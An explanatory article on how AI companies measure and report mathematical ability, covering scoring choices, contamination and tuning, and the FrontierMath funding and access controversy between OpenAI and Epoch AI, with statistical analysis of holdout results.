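# Mathematicians' objections to AI companies' claims of mathematical ability

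## How companies measure and report AI's mathematical ability

Since late 2024, the companies that build large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions by generating text) have used mathematics to demonstrate their products' abilities. They first published scores on sets of test problems, then results on olympiad papers, then solutions to problems that no mathematician had solved. Research mathematicians have objected at every stage, citing undisclosed funding for a test, privileged access to its questions, announcements with little detail about how a result was obtained, poor credit to earlier work, and claims that a correct answer shows understanding. AI has since proved major theorems, which has weakened some of these complaints, but others never depended on whether the mathematics was right. Much of the dispute is about how a company arrived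 at a score or a proof, and how much of that process an outsider can check.

### Why mathematics

A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and a program can often tell which. Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, puts the attraction this way: mathematics demands precise step-by-step reasoning, and checking it needs neither subjective judgement nor expensive tests. The MATH dataset of 2021, a collection of 12,500 problems from school competitions, is a good example of the mechanics. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, had each model put its final answer inside a typographical box. A short program then read the contents of the box and compared them with the stored answer, allowing for different ways of writing the same number. Nobody had to read the working. The outcome is a percentage,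 which looks well on a chart beside last year's percentage and beside a human one. (A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, got 18 out of 20 on a sample.)

Checkable answers are also useful for training. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, describe reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded if its attempt passes a check and shifts towards whatever earned the reward. Few subjects offer a clearer basis for reward than mathematics, where a model can be rewarded for a correct answer or a valid proof. Companies therefore train their models heavily in the subject they test them on, and a strong result there may not carry over to work without a known answer to check against.

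### What a company can offer as evidence

The most common evidence is a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Most mathematical benchmarks consist of *final-answer problems*, whose answer is a number or expression that a program can check without looking at the reasoning. A solution can therefore be marked correct even if its reasoning is flawed. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues noted this problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the same objection to much harder benchmarks. Benchmark writers at least try to rule out lucky guesses. In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions, mostly at a workshop in Leipzig, under a rule that a reader with several guesses should have no realistic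 chance of hitting the answer. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues admit in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) that this rule was sometimes hard to meet, because several questions turned out to have very few possible answers.

A *proof problem* requires a full argument, which an expert or a proof checker must judge. This makes the reasoning visible, but the result depends on the grader. Expert marking is slow, so these tests tend to be small, and readers cannot tell from a total score alone how strict the marking was or who chose the markers.

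A *formal proof* removes most of that judgement. Its author writes it in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step, including the many logical details that, as Asperti and colleagues point out, even rigorous prose proofs leave out. This leaves almost no doubt about correctness. There can still be doubt about which theorem the proof establishes, because somebody has to translate the original statement into the formal language, and a mistake in translation produces a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The checked file also doesn't record who had the idea.

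Finally, a company can point to an open problem that its model has solved. Such a problem has no answer key to leak, and mathematicians may want the result for its own sake. But companies usually don't report how many problems the model attempted. If a company tried 500 open problems and announced only the three it solved, the announcement would be true, but readers couldn't work out the success rate. Using a list fixed in advance avoids this. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation that builds and runs AI tests, keeps such a list, which held 15 unsolved problems when Skuse described it.

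Claims about open problems also raise the question of *autonomy*, the degree to which a system produced a result without mathematical help from people. An announcement's wording can leave this unclear. For more than a decade, the best result on close pairs of prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs lie at most 246 apart; the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a new model, that Astra had "helped establish" a bound of 186. That phrase could mean anything from finding the whole argument to tidying up a calculation. OpenAI published the proof, so specialists can check the mathematics, but it published only an abridged version of the model's reasoning, which makes it harder to determine who did which parts of the work.

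### The choices behind one score

OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's funding. Such a score depends on a series of decisions, beginning with who writes the problems and who owns them. The owner decides who may see the questions and who corrects the answer key. Answer keys do contain mistakes. While testing models on the Leipzig questions, the organisers had authors correct four answers, and three of the corrected answers matched what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given and been marked wrong for.

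OpenAI tested its own models, either in its research environment or through its API, and warned that the public ChatGPT might give slightly different output. Companies' tests of their own products invite suspicion, but one check is fairly reassuring. Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, with scores that eight developers had reported or endorsed, and found no difference larger than chance would explain. The comparison covered only one model per developer, with a standard error of two to three points, so it could easily miss slight inflation, but it is evidence against wholesale fabrication.

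Some of the best-known results came from *internal models*, which companies have built but not made available to anyone else, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. OpenAI's 2025 olympiad system was an internal model, and three former medallists evaluated its solutions, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5 to launch soon as OpenAI showcases major AI milestone*.

Scores also depend on the *harness*, the code that calls a model many times, with tools and checks, to produce one answer. The starkest recent measurement of its effect comes from outside mathematics, on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories,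 it scored 99.9%, and the run cost less. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for those settings in July, and the company says they better match real-world performance. That is a reasonable argument about what a customer will get, but it doesn't justify comparing models that were run with different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the previous model scored with the standard harness.

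Mathematical scores also depend on the test conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 of the 100 Leipzig questions when it could search the web but not run code. It solved 90 when Stump and colleagues let it run code and also raised its reasoning effort to the maximum, so the gain can't be attributed to either change alone.

Whoever runs a test also chooses the model's effort, meaning how much computing it may use before it answers. Under its tables, OpenAI states that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", so it reports the best result from the settings it tried. How much this raises a model's reported score depends on the harness. In ARC Prize's figures, scores across the six effort settings range from 96.7% to 99.9% with the richer harness and from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard one.

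Last, a person or a program grades the responses. Another language model often grades final answers by comparing them with the answer key. The Leipzig group used two models as judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also among the models being tested. This overlap matters less than it would for proofs, because the judges had a key to compare against.

### Many attempts, one reported answer

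The number of attempts deserves separate treatment, because small differences in the rule produce large differences in the score. *Best-of-n selection* means making *n* attempts at a problem and reporting only the best one. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 20% of single attempts. It fails with probability 0.8, and it fails ten independent times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 0.107. The chance of at least one success is therefore

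1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

A model that fails four times in five has become, without any improvement, one that succeeds nine times in ten.

This arithmetic works for one problem at a time. It breaks down if someone feeds in an average over many problems, as the Leipzig data show. Three models attempted each of the 100 questions 20 times:

| Model | Questions solved in all 20 attempts | Share of all attempts correct | Questions solved at least once |
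|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 52% | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 20% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 15% | 44 |

If Claude Opus 4.7 had the same 15% chance of solving every question on each attempt, it would have solved about 96 of the 100 within 20 attempts. It actually solved 44 and failed every attempt at the other 56. The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Gemini has a higher average success rate per attempt than Claude, but Claude solved more questions at least once, so a company free to choose the rule could truthfully claim second place for either model.

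When a model makes many attempts at a problem, a correct answer among them is of little use unless someone or something can identify it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows how much the method of choosing an answer can raise a score. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the US olympiad, the company's o1 model averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. OpenAI published all three figures with their conditions.

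Automatic selection has limits. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct, and used it to choose from a pool of attempts. Results improved up to about 400 attempts per problem and then declined, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. Voting works when many attempts end in the same number, but it is poorly suited to proofs because two proofs of a theorem seldom match line by line. Software can check a formal proof, so failed attempts waste only computing time. For an ordinary proof, a mathematician may well make the selection, and picking the sound argument out of fifty is a mathematical contribution to the result, even if the company describes the result as autonomous.

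### Leaks, secrecy and tuning

*Data contamination* is the presence of test problems, their solutions or close variants in a model's training material or in anything the model can look up. To measure it, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a public set of school word problems that OpenAI had released in 2021. People could barely tell the new problems from the old, but some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new ones. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old questions, and the leading models showed almost no drop. Phi-2, a small model that lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so leaked questions had inflated its score but did not account for all of it.

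The new collection served as a *holdout set*, test material that its owner keeps from the developer so that others can check the developer's scores independently. The secrecy is never complete, because an evaluator has to send the questions to the company's servers to test a closed model. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies typically do not train on questions sent this way, but held back some other problems in case they were wrong.

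Test questions soon become less reliable measures of ability once they are public. The Leipzig set has been public, without answers, since June 2026, and its authors expect future models to do better on it for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability. They suspect that publication may already have helped the models they tested in September, the best of which solved 91 questions in one attempt. Publication can hardly explain most of that score, since GPT-5.5 Pro had solved 88 within three attempts by early June.

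*Tuning to the test* means using a benchmark's scores to guide a model's development without training on the problems themselves, so it can happen even if the problems never leak. A team that builds thirty variants of a model and releases the one with the highest score has fitted its product to that benchmark, even if nobody on the team has read the questions. The code surrounding the model, called the harness, can also be fitted to a benchmark, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that customising the harness for each model carries this risk. Tuning and contamination look alike to outsiders because both produce a high score that drops when the model is tested on fresh problems.

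### How the older benchmarks wore out

In 2021 the standard tests looked likely to stay hard for years. GSM8K held 8,500 problems that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve, and the best models of the day could not do so reliably. On MATH, language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that at the current rate a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach even 40%. They concluded that progress would need new algorithms. By September 2024 o1 had scored 94.8% on MATH, and OpenAI said that both tests were no longer effective at distinguishing the leading models. In a simplified model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on one hard benchmark measures a system's general capability about five times more precisely than a score of 95%. Companies that wanted to show further progress needed harder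 problems, and evaluators who worried about contamination wanted problems that had never been online. In November 2024 Epoch AI presented FrontierMath as a source of problems that met both needs.

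## FrontierMath and OpenAI's undisclosed funding, 2024 to January 2025

More than 60 mathematicians worked on the FrontierMath benchmark in 2024, including professors, question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Epoch AI launched the benchmark that November. Six weeks later, OpenAI presented a new model, o3, reporting a FrontierMath score more than ten times the previous best. The public learned on the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. About a month later, it emerged that OpenAI also owned the problems and had the solutions, which many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known.

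### How Epoch built the test

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) set out the rules at the launch on 8 November 2024. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check: a whole number, a matrix, or an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. One sample problem concerns Artin's primitive root conjecture in number theory, and another requires a polynomial of degree 19 with a prescribed structure. Neither requires the solver to submit a proof. Reviewers looked for shortcuts and tried to keep the chance of a lucky guess below 1%. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in twenty, an estimate that proved far too low.

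Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or put them into Overleaf or Colab, online services for writing papers and running code. When Epoch assembled a harder set in 2025, participants had to agree to communicate only through the messaging app Signal because, according to Scientific American, a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems from it.

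Epoch's payments for this work are known only at second hand. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about the risks of AI, a commenter called flying buttress cited Epoch's job advertisements, which offered $300 to $1,000 a problem, depending on quality, and a base rate of $2,000 a month for full-time contributors. Assuming about 1,000 problems, the commenter guessed that the whole project cost between $400,000 and $2 million. At the advertised per-problem rates, fees for the 300 problems that OpenAI commissioned would total $90,000 to $300,000, before salaries and reviewing.

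Besiroglu and colleagues tested six models on the problems, including OpenAI's o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models could write and run Python code and had ample time, but none solved more than 2% of the problems. The test used the 22 October version, which had 119 problems according to systems-analysis.ru, so no model solved more than two. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who looked at some of the research-level questions, found them "at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems". Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, expected such problems to "resist AIs for several years at least".

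### The o3 score

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. According to an automatic transcript, Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, OpenAI's head of research called FrontierMath the toughest mathematical benchmark available and said it was made up of novel, unpublished problems. He said that every other available model scored under 2%, while o3 scored over 25% in "aggressive" settings, meaning that it used a great deal of computing on each problem. Nobody on the stream mentioned OpenAI's part in creating the test.

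The president of the foundation behind ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles that OpenAI showed next, appeared and confirmed the score on that test himself, but no one did the same for FrontierMath. OpenAI ran the FrontierMath evaluation alone, without Epoch AI's involvement, according to Epoch's archived results page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

OpenAI's chart, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, showed a score of 25.2% for o3 and 2.0% for the best earlier model. Epoch had tested the earlier models on 119 problems with its own harness, while OpenAI used the 180 problems of the 26 November version, its own harness and probably much more computing power. But these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote that o1-preview solved about 2% of the problems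 with one attempt at each, and only about 6% when one success in eight attempts was enough. He had forecast a score of 25% for the end of 2025 and called o3's result a major leap.

A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. It matters which 45, because the problems vary widely in difficulty. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said the day after the stream that a quarter of them were at the level of olympiads and strong undergraduates, half needed a serious graduate background, and the last quarter needed research experience. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post of January 2025, concluded that a model could score 25% by solving only the easiest quarter, although FrontierMath was known for its hardest problems.

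Glazer's figures suggest that o3 did better than that. He said that of the problems Epoch had seen models solve, about 40% came from the easiest tier, 50% from the middle one and 10% from the hardest. LessWrong commenters disagreed about whether he was including o3. If he was, and the same split applies to its 45 answers, o3 solved about 40% of the easiest problems, 25% of the middle ones and 10% of the hardest, or four or five research-level problems. That was a real advance on any earlier model, but a smaller one than "25%" would have suggested to someone who had Tao's remark in mind.

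### How the arrangement came out

The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, about seven hours before the livestream, Epoch posted a fifth version with a new line: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers could not tell from this line that OpenAI had commissioned the problems, or that OpenAI could read them.

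In January 2025 an Epoch contractor wrote on LessWrong, under the name meemi, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that Epoch had not actively told the mathematicians about the funding on or before 20 December. The contractor thought most of them believed that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. The contractor also passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them for validation, which can mean checking models during development.

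Six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath confirmed to Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, that they had not known OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Hong reported this on X, according to techcom.pages.dev's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*, a copy of a TechCrunch article.

Besiroglu replied to the contractor's post and admitted a mistake. He confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* reprints much of his reply. On 21 January, Fortune's *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that Gary Marcus, a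 long-standing critic of claims about human-level AI, had called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". OpenAI had not yet answered the magazine's question about whether it had used the problems in training. By 24 January, Besiroglu had apologised again and Epoch had published the main terms of the deal, according to a summary that bruce, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, updated that day.

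### What the contract gave OpenAI

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. It could see the statements and solutions of 250 and was to receive only the statements of the other 50, the holdout set. Epoch may test any company's model on all 300 and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

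| Material | OpenAI | Epoch AI | Other AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 problems, statements and solutions | Yes | Yes | Only with OpenAI's written permission |
| 50 holdout problems, statements | Yes | Yes | Only with OpenAI's written permission |
| 50 holdout problems, solutions | No | Yes | No |

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI had approached several other possible funders before it settled on OpenAI. Epoch as a whole also had other funders. Its *Our funding* page lists a $4.1 million grant in April 2024 from Coefficient Giving, the foundation then called Open Philanthropy. The page also lists OpenAI's contract for developing FrontierMath, but doesn't give an amount.

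The terms that Epoch published do not include the ban on training, which rested on what Besiroglu called a verbal agreement. His critics on LessWrong found this hard to believe because the contract covered ownership, publicity and access in such detail, and several asked why Epoch had not obtained the promise in writing.

The holdout set was supposed to make trust unnecessary. If a model had memorised answers, it should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the 50 whose solutions it lacked. For a model that solves a quarter of all problems, chance gives the holdout score a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 percentage points. Including the smaller uncertainty in the score on the other 250 problems, the gap between the two scores would have to reach about 13 points before anyone could confidently rule out luck. A model whose true ability was 12% and whose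 score had risen to 25% through memorised answers would be barely detectable, so the set could expose wholesale cheating but not a modest advantage.

Because OpenAI has the 50 statements, its staff or models could in principle work on those problems at leisure, which weakens the check a little further. Any test of o3 would have sent the statements through OpenAI's servers anyway, but they would be harder to pick out there, among millions of other questions, than in a labelled file.

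### Where Epoch's accounts differ

Epoch gave two slightly different accounts of what it had been free to tell contributors. Besiroglu wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later wrote that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements can be true if Epoch could say "an AI company" but could not name OpenAI. In that case, the contract would explain why contributors did not know the sponsor's name, but not why many of them did not know there was an industry sponsor at all. Epoch conceded that it should have told them more systematically.

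The contract also explains less about the timing than early reports implied. Meyer wrote that OpenAI had apparently instructed Epoch to keep quiet until the day OpenAI unveiled o3. Epoch says it needed permission to name OpenAI in public, asked for it before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. So Epoch launched the benchmark while its request was still pending, though it could have waited or at least mentioned an unnamed industry sponsor. Once it had permission, Epoch announced the partnership but did not mention ownership or access for another month. It has not blamed the contract for that omission. The contractor who raised the alarm offered the innocent explanation that Epoch had around 20 staff, and those who recruited mathematicians may not have been the ones who negotiated with OpenAI.

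The second discrepancy concerns the holdout set. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed, describing a set OpenAI had not seen "that enables us to independently verify model capabilities". Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch was "currently developing" it, and a note in bruce's summary records his correction that no such set existed yet. Epoch's clarification supports Glazer's account, describing the 50 problems as still being finalised. When OpenAI announced its December score, there was therefore no holdout set to check it against. Asperti and colleagues, who call the o3 result "somewhat controversial" in their later survey, write that Epoch "only retained a 50-problem holdout", which suggests the set existed earlier than it did.

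Glazer also appears to have promised more than the contract allowed. He said OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to the holdout problems and that the test would be "airtight", but under the published terms OpenAI was to receive the statements of those problems. The promise of no prior exposure could be kept only if Epoch tested o3 before handing them over.

### Training on the problems

Much of the public alarm was over the possibility that o3 had learned the answers. On the day of the livestream, Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, had described FrontierMath as "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated" and its contents as "held-out" problems, in posts collected in thezvi's *o3, Oh My*. The guarantee depended on OpenAI's own conduct with a file it already had, though many readers probably assumed that someone other than OpenAI was holding the problems out.

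McAleese gave a much more specific account in January. He wrote that OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath long after freezing o3's training data, and had not trained on anything derived from the problems, inspired by them or aimed at them. The dates partly support this. OpenAI tested o3 on a version dated 26 November, 24 days before the livestream. The contractor who had first complained said that problem writing began around September, and came to think that there had been too little time for the benchmark to guide o3. The dates are not conclusive, because 119 problems existed by 22 October and OpenAI could have received those before the rest.

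Glazer wrote that, in his personal opinion, the score was "legit", in the sense that OpenAI had not trained on the dataset, and that the company had no incentive to lie about its internal results. He added that Epoch could not vouch for the figure until it had tested the model itself.

His confidence has a good argument behind it. A laboratory that spends heavily on training needs to know whether its models are improving, and it ruins one of its few hard tests if it lets the answers leak into the training data. Besiroglu and McAleese both made this point, and even *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, though critical, considered the dataset too valuable for OpenAI to waste by memorising it. The argument works better against deliberate cheating than against accidents, since companies train on enormous collections of text and may not notice everything in them. It also ignores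 the publicity a company gets from a high score, whether or not the score is sound.

It also emerged that December that OpenAI had trained the o3 that took the ARC puzzles on 75% of ARC's public training set, which Marcus and others learned only after the livestream. The rules allowed this, and thezvi saw nothing wrong with it. But sceptics who had just learned that "general" could include some practice on the puzzles were reluctant to accept "uncontaminated" on trust.

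No evidence has come out that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath. As of January 2025, the complaint was that OpenAI could have done so, and that outsiders had to take its word that it had not.

### Tuning to the test

The argument that laboratories value clean tests rebuts the charge that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, but it makes it more plausible that OpenAI used the benchmark to tune its models. A hard, uncontaminated test is valuable to a developer largely because it shows which changes to a model work. The LessWrong contractor asked for an example of an "incredibly valuable" use of such a dataset that did not guide development at all.

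*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* describes one way this could happen. A company may train a second model, called a process reward model, to score individual steps of reasoning, and use the scores to steer the main model towards promising lines. To choose between versions of the reward model, the company needs difficult problems with known answers, and FrontierMath would be well suited to this. The main model would never train on a FrontierMath problem, so the company would technically keep the verbal agreement, but the benchmark would still have influenced the product. The post argues that a ban on training left room for this, but does not allege that OpenAI did it.

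Tuning can have two different effects, which the debate in January 2025 often confused. One is to inflate a score. Suppose a company tests 20 variants of a model on 180 problems, and each variant has a true success rate of 25% and independent luck. The best of the 20 would score about 31% on average, 6 points above its true rate. The real gain would be smaller because variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. Choosing the luckiest variant could add a few points to o3's result, but it could not raise a model's score from 2% to 25%.

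Tuning can also make the model better at mathematics, in which case the higher score reflects real improvement. Several of the LessWrong critics considered this the worse outcome. They feared that a benchmark meant to warn the world about AI's progress would speed up that progress, because a company that can run a hard test whenever it likes can try many small changes and keep those that help. A test that an outside body runs only on finished models gives much less guidance. Others in the same discussion thought the effect was small. They argued that OpenAI could have set aside some of its own training problems for the same purpose, or hired mathematicians to write new ones, which would have meant a short delay.

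McAleese denied that OpenAI had used FrontierMath for tuning as well as for training. He wrote that the benchmark had not guided the company's work on o1 or o3, and that OpenAI looked at o3's results on it only after choosing the version to announce. If that is right, the selection effect in the example above could not have affected the December score. The contractor accepted that spreading the rumour about validation had been wrong if McAleese's statement was true. However, the denial covered only those two models, and OpenAI kept its access to FrontierMath. The published terms did not stop the company from consulting the benchmark at every stage of developing later models.

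### Access denied to rivals

Hong's six mathematicians objected in particular to OpenAI having access to the problems when its competitors did not. This is unfair even if no one cheated, because a company that has the problems can see which kinds of question its model gets wrong and can rerun the test after each change. Competitors without the problems get little more than a score, but their results appear on the same chart.

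Epoch replied that it could test whichever models it liked and publish what it found, and it has done so. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 without a non-disclosure agreement or any say over publication. In 2026 Epoch tested a Google system on the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch typed in the problems and collected the answers itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work in progress. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports 23 correct answers out of 48, a record at the time. The result shows that a company could set a record without having seen the problems, but it isn't a fair comparison with other models because the system ran without Epoch's usual limits on computing.

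There was also a practical reason to let a company run the test itself. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that o3's attempt at the ARC puzzles had cost OpenAI about $400,000 in computing, a trivial sum for the company but equal to two or three researchers' salaries at Epoch. A non-profit that insisted on doing all the testing might never see what an expensive model could do. This justifies giving a developer the questions, but it is a weaker reason for giving it the solutions, since Epoch could have marked the answers itself.

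Sharing the full set with every company would have made the competition fairer but increased the risk of contamination. Withholding the solutions from every company would have addressed both problems, but OpenAI would then have been paying for a test it could not mark itself. Epoch AI's current results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, still carries a notice that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark.

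### What the contributors had agreed to

The mathematicians had sold their work with a mistaken understanding of who would use it, so their complaint about consent would stand even if OpenAI had never opened the file. Epoch conceded almost all of this. It wrote that many contributors had been unaware of the details, and it began contacting them individually to answer their questions.

Some contributors had moral reasons to care who funded the work. Epoch studies where AI is heading, partly so that society can prepare, and several contributors came from circles that regard faster progress as dangerous. When someone suggested that some would have refused had they known an AI company was the sponsor, the LessWrong contractor replied that this was "definitely true". The contractor also noted that people will often work for less at a non-profit funded mainly by philanthropy than on a commission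 from OpenAI, so not disclosing the funding may have saved OpenAI money at the contributors' expense.

Not everyone felt deceived. Lionel Levine, a mathematician who wrote for the benchmark, said that anyone reading between the lines could tell from the beginning that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. He was unsure whether the work did more for AI safety or for AI capabilities, and he drafted an email withdrawing but never sent it. He later thought staying had been the right decision. His account shows that a contributor could guess who the sponsor was, but not that contributors knew the sponsor would own the problems and read the solutions. Nobody has published a count of how many contributors knew each of these things. The firm figure is Hong's six, out of a group that Epoch put at more than 60 and the contractor at about 100.

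Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part, and to disclose both to the public without being asked. The promise was soon tested, because OpenAI had already commissioned another set of even harder problems, which it would also own.

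## What became of the FrontierMath scores, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, which let Epoch AI run its own test of the model on FrontierMath. The released o3 solved about 10% of the problems, compared with the 25.2% OpenAI had announced in December 2024. Epoch also tested later OpenAI models on problems whose answers OpenAI did not have, which provided some evidence on whether OpenAI had trained on the test. In 2026, Epoch found errors in 42% of its problems, and the corrected scores were much higher.

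### The released o3

Epoch published its o3 result on 18 April, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). OpenAI's December chart had already shown a lower-bound score for o3 that matched Epoch's, according to *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, BusinessGhana's copy of a TechCrunch report.

OpenAI and Epoch had tested different models. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its puzzles, said that the public o3 was "a different model" tuned for chat and products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the public model for speed and cost, which might cause its benchmark results to differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model also did much worse than the preview on ARC Prize's reasoning tests. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath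 can't explain a drop on another organisation's test, so the change of model probably accounts for much of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's FrontierMath scores.

Computing power is another likely cause, since OpenAI's higher score came from its "aggressive" settings. Epoch AI now stops a model after a million tokens (words or pieces of words). It raised that limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it, so the limit in April 2025 was presumably about 100,000. Epoch also suspected that OpenAI had used a more powerful harness. Its own harness was fairly simple. It let the model reason, run Python programs for up to 30 seconds at a time, and submit a short function that returned the answer.

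Epoch's last suggestion was that the problems differed, since OpenAI had used 180 and Epoch used 290. This can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, and o3 could also have solved the ten problems that Epoch had by then made public and left out of its test, o3 would have scored only 39 out of 180, or 22%.

So the low score supports the complaint that OpenAI had advertised a result from a model and settings that its customers never received, but it is not in itself a sign that OpenAI had trained on the answers. Customers soon got a model with a similar score. By April, Epoch's lead mathematician had found that o4-mini, a smaller model, could solve about 20% of the questions, according to Scientific American.

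### Problems whose answers OpenAI did not have

Epoch calls the original 300 problems Tiers 1–3. In 2025 it added Tier 4, 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. It made a few problems from each set public, leaving 290 from Tiers 1–3 and 48 from Tier 4 for private testing. The planned holdout set of 50 became 53, according to a March 2025 post, evidently by Epoch, on the social-media aggregator Lightnews.

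OpenAI has the statements of those 53 problems but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected to this arrangement in early 2025. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he complained that Epoch's agreement with OpenAI ruled out a test on problems that nobody at the company had seen. Tier 4 comes closer to the test he wanted. OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the private problems. Epoch keeps both for the other 20, although OpenAI's servers receive the statements during a test.

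Epoch AI reported the split for three models. The first row below comes from its *FrontierMath Tier 4* (October 2025), the second from *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* (January 2026), and the last two from *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and test | Solved, OpenAI had the answers | Solved, Epoch withheld the answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, at least once in two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
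| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI's models had learned the answers in the company's file, they should have done better on the problems in the middle column. On Tier 4 they did worse on those problems every time. Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed "no evidence of over-fitting". But a gap as large as that model's, in either direction, would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the withheld problems may have been easier or contained fewer errors. Epoch could check this by splitting the scores of Google's and Anthropic's models in the same way, since neither company has the answers to any of the problems. The three announcements give the split only for OpenAI's models.

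On Tiers 1–3, the difference is in the direction the critics would have predicted. Epoch correctly says that it isn't statistically significant, but this isn't very reassuring because the holdout set is too small to detect much.

A score of 25% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points on 300 problems. On 50 problems the margin is about 12 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 37%. With the same allowance for chance, GPT-5.4 Pro's true score could be anywhere from 5 points higher on the withheld problems to 25 points higher on those OpenAI had. The data are therefore consistent with either no unfair advantage or a substantial one.

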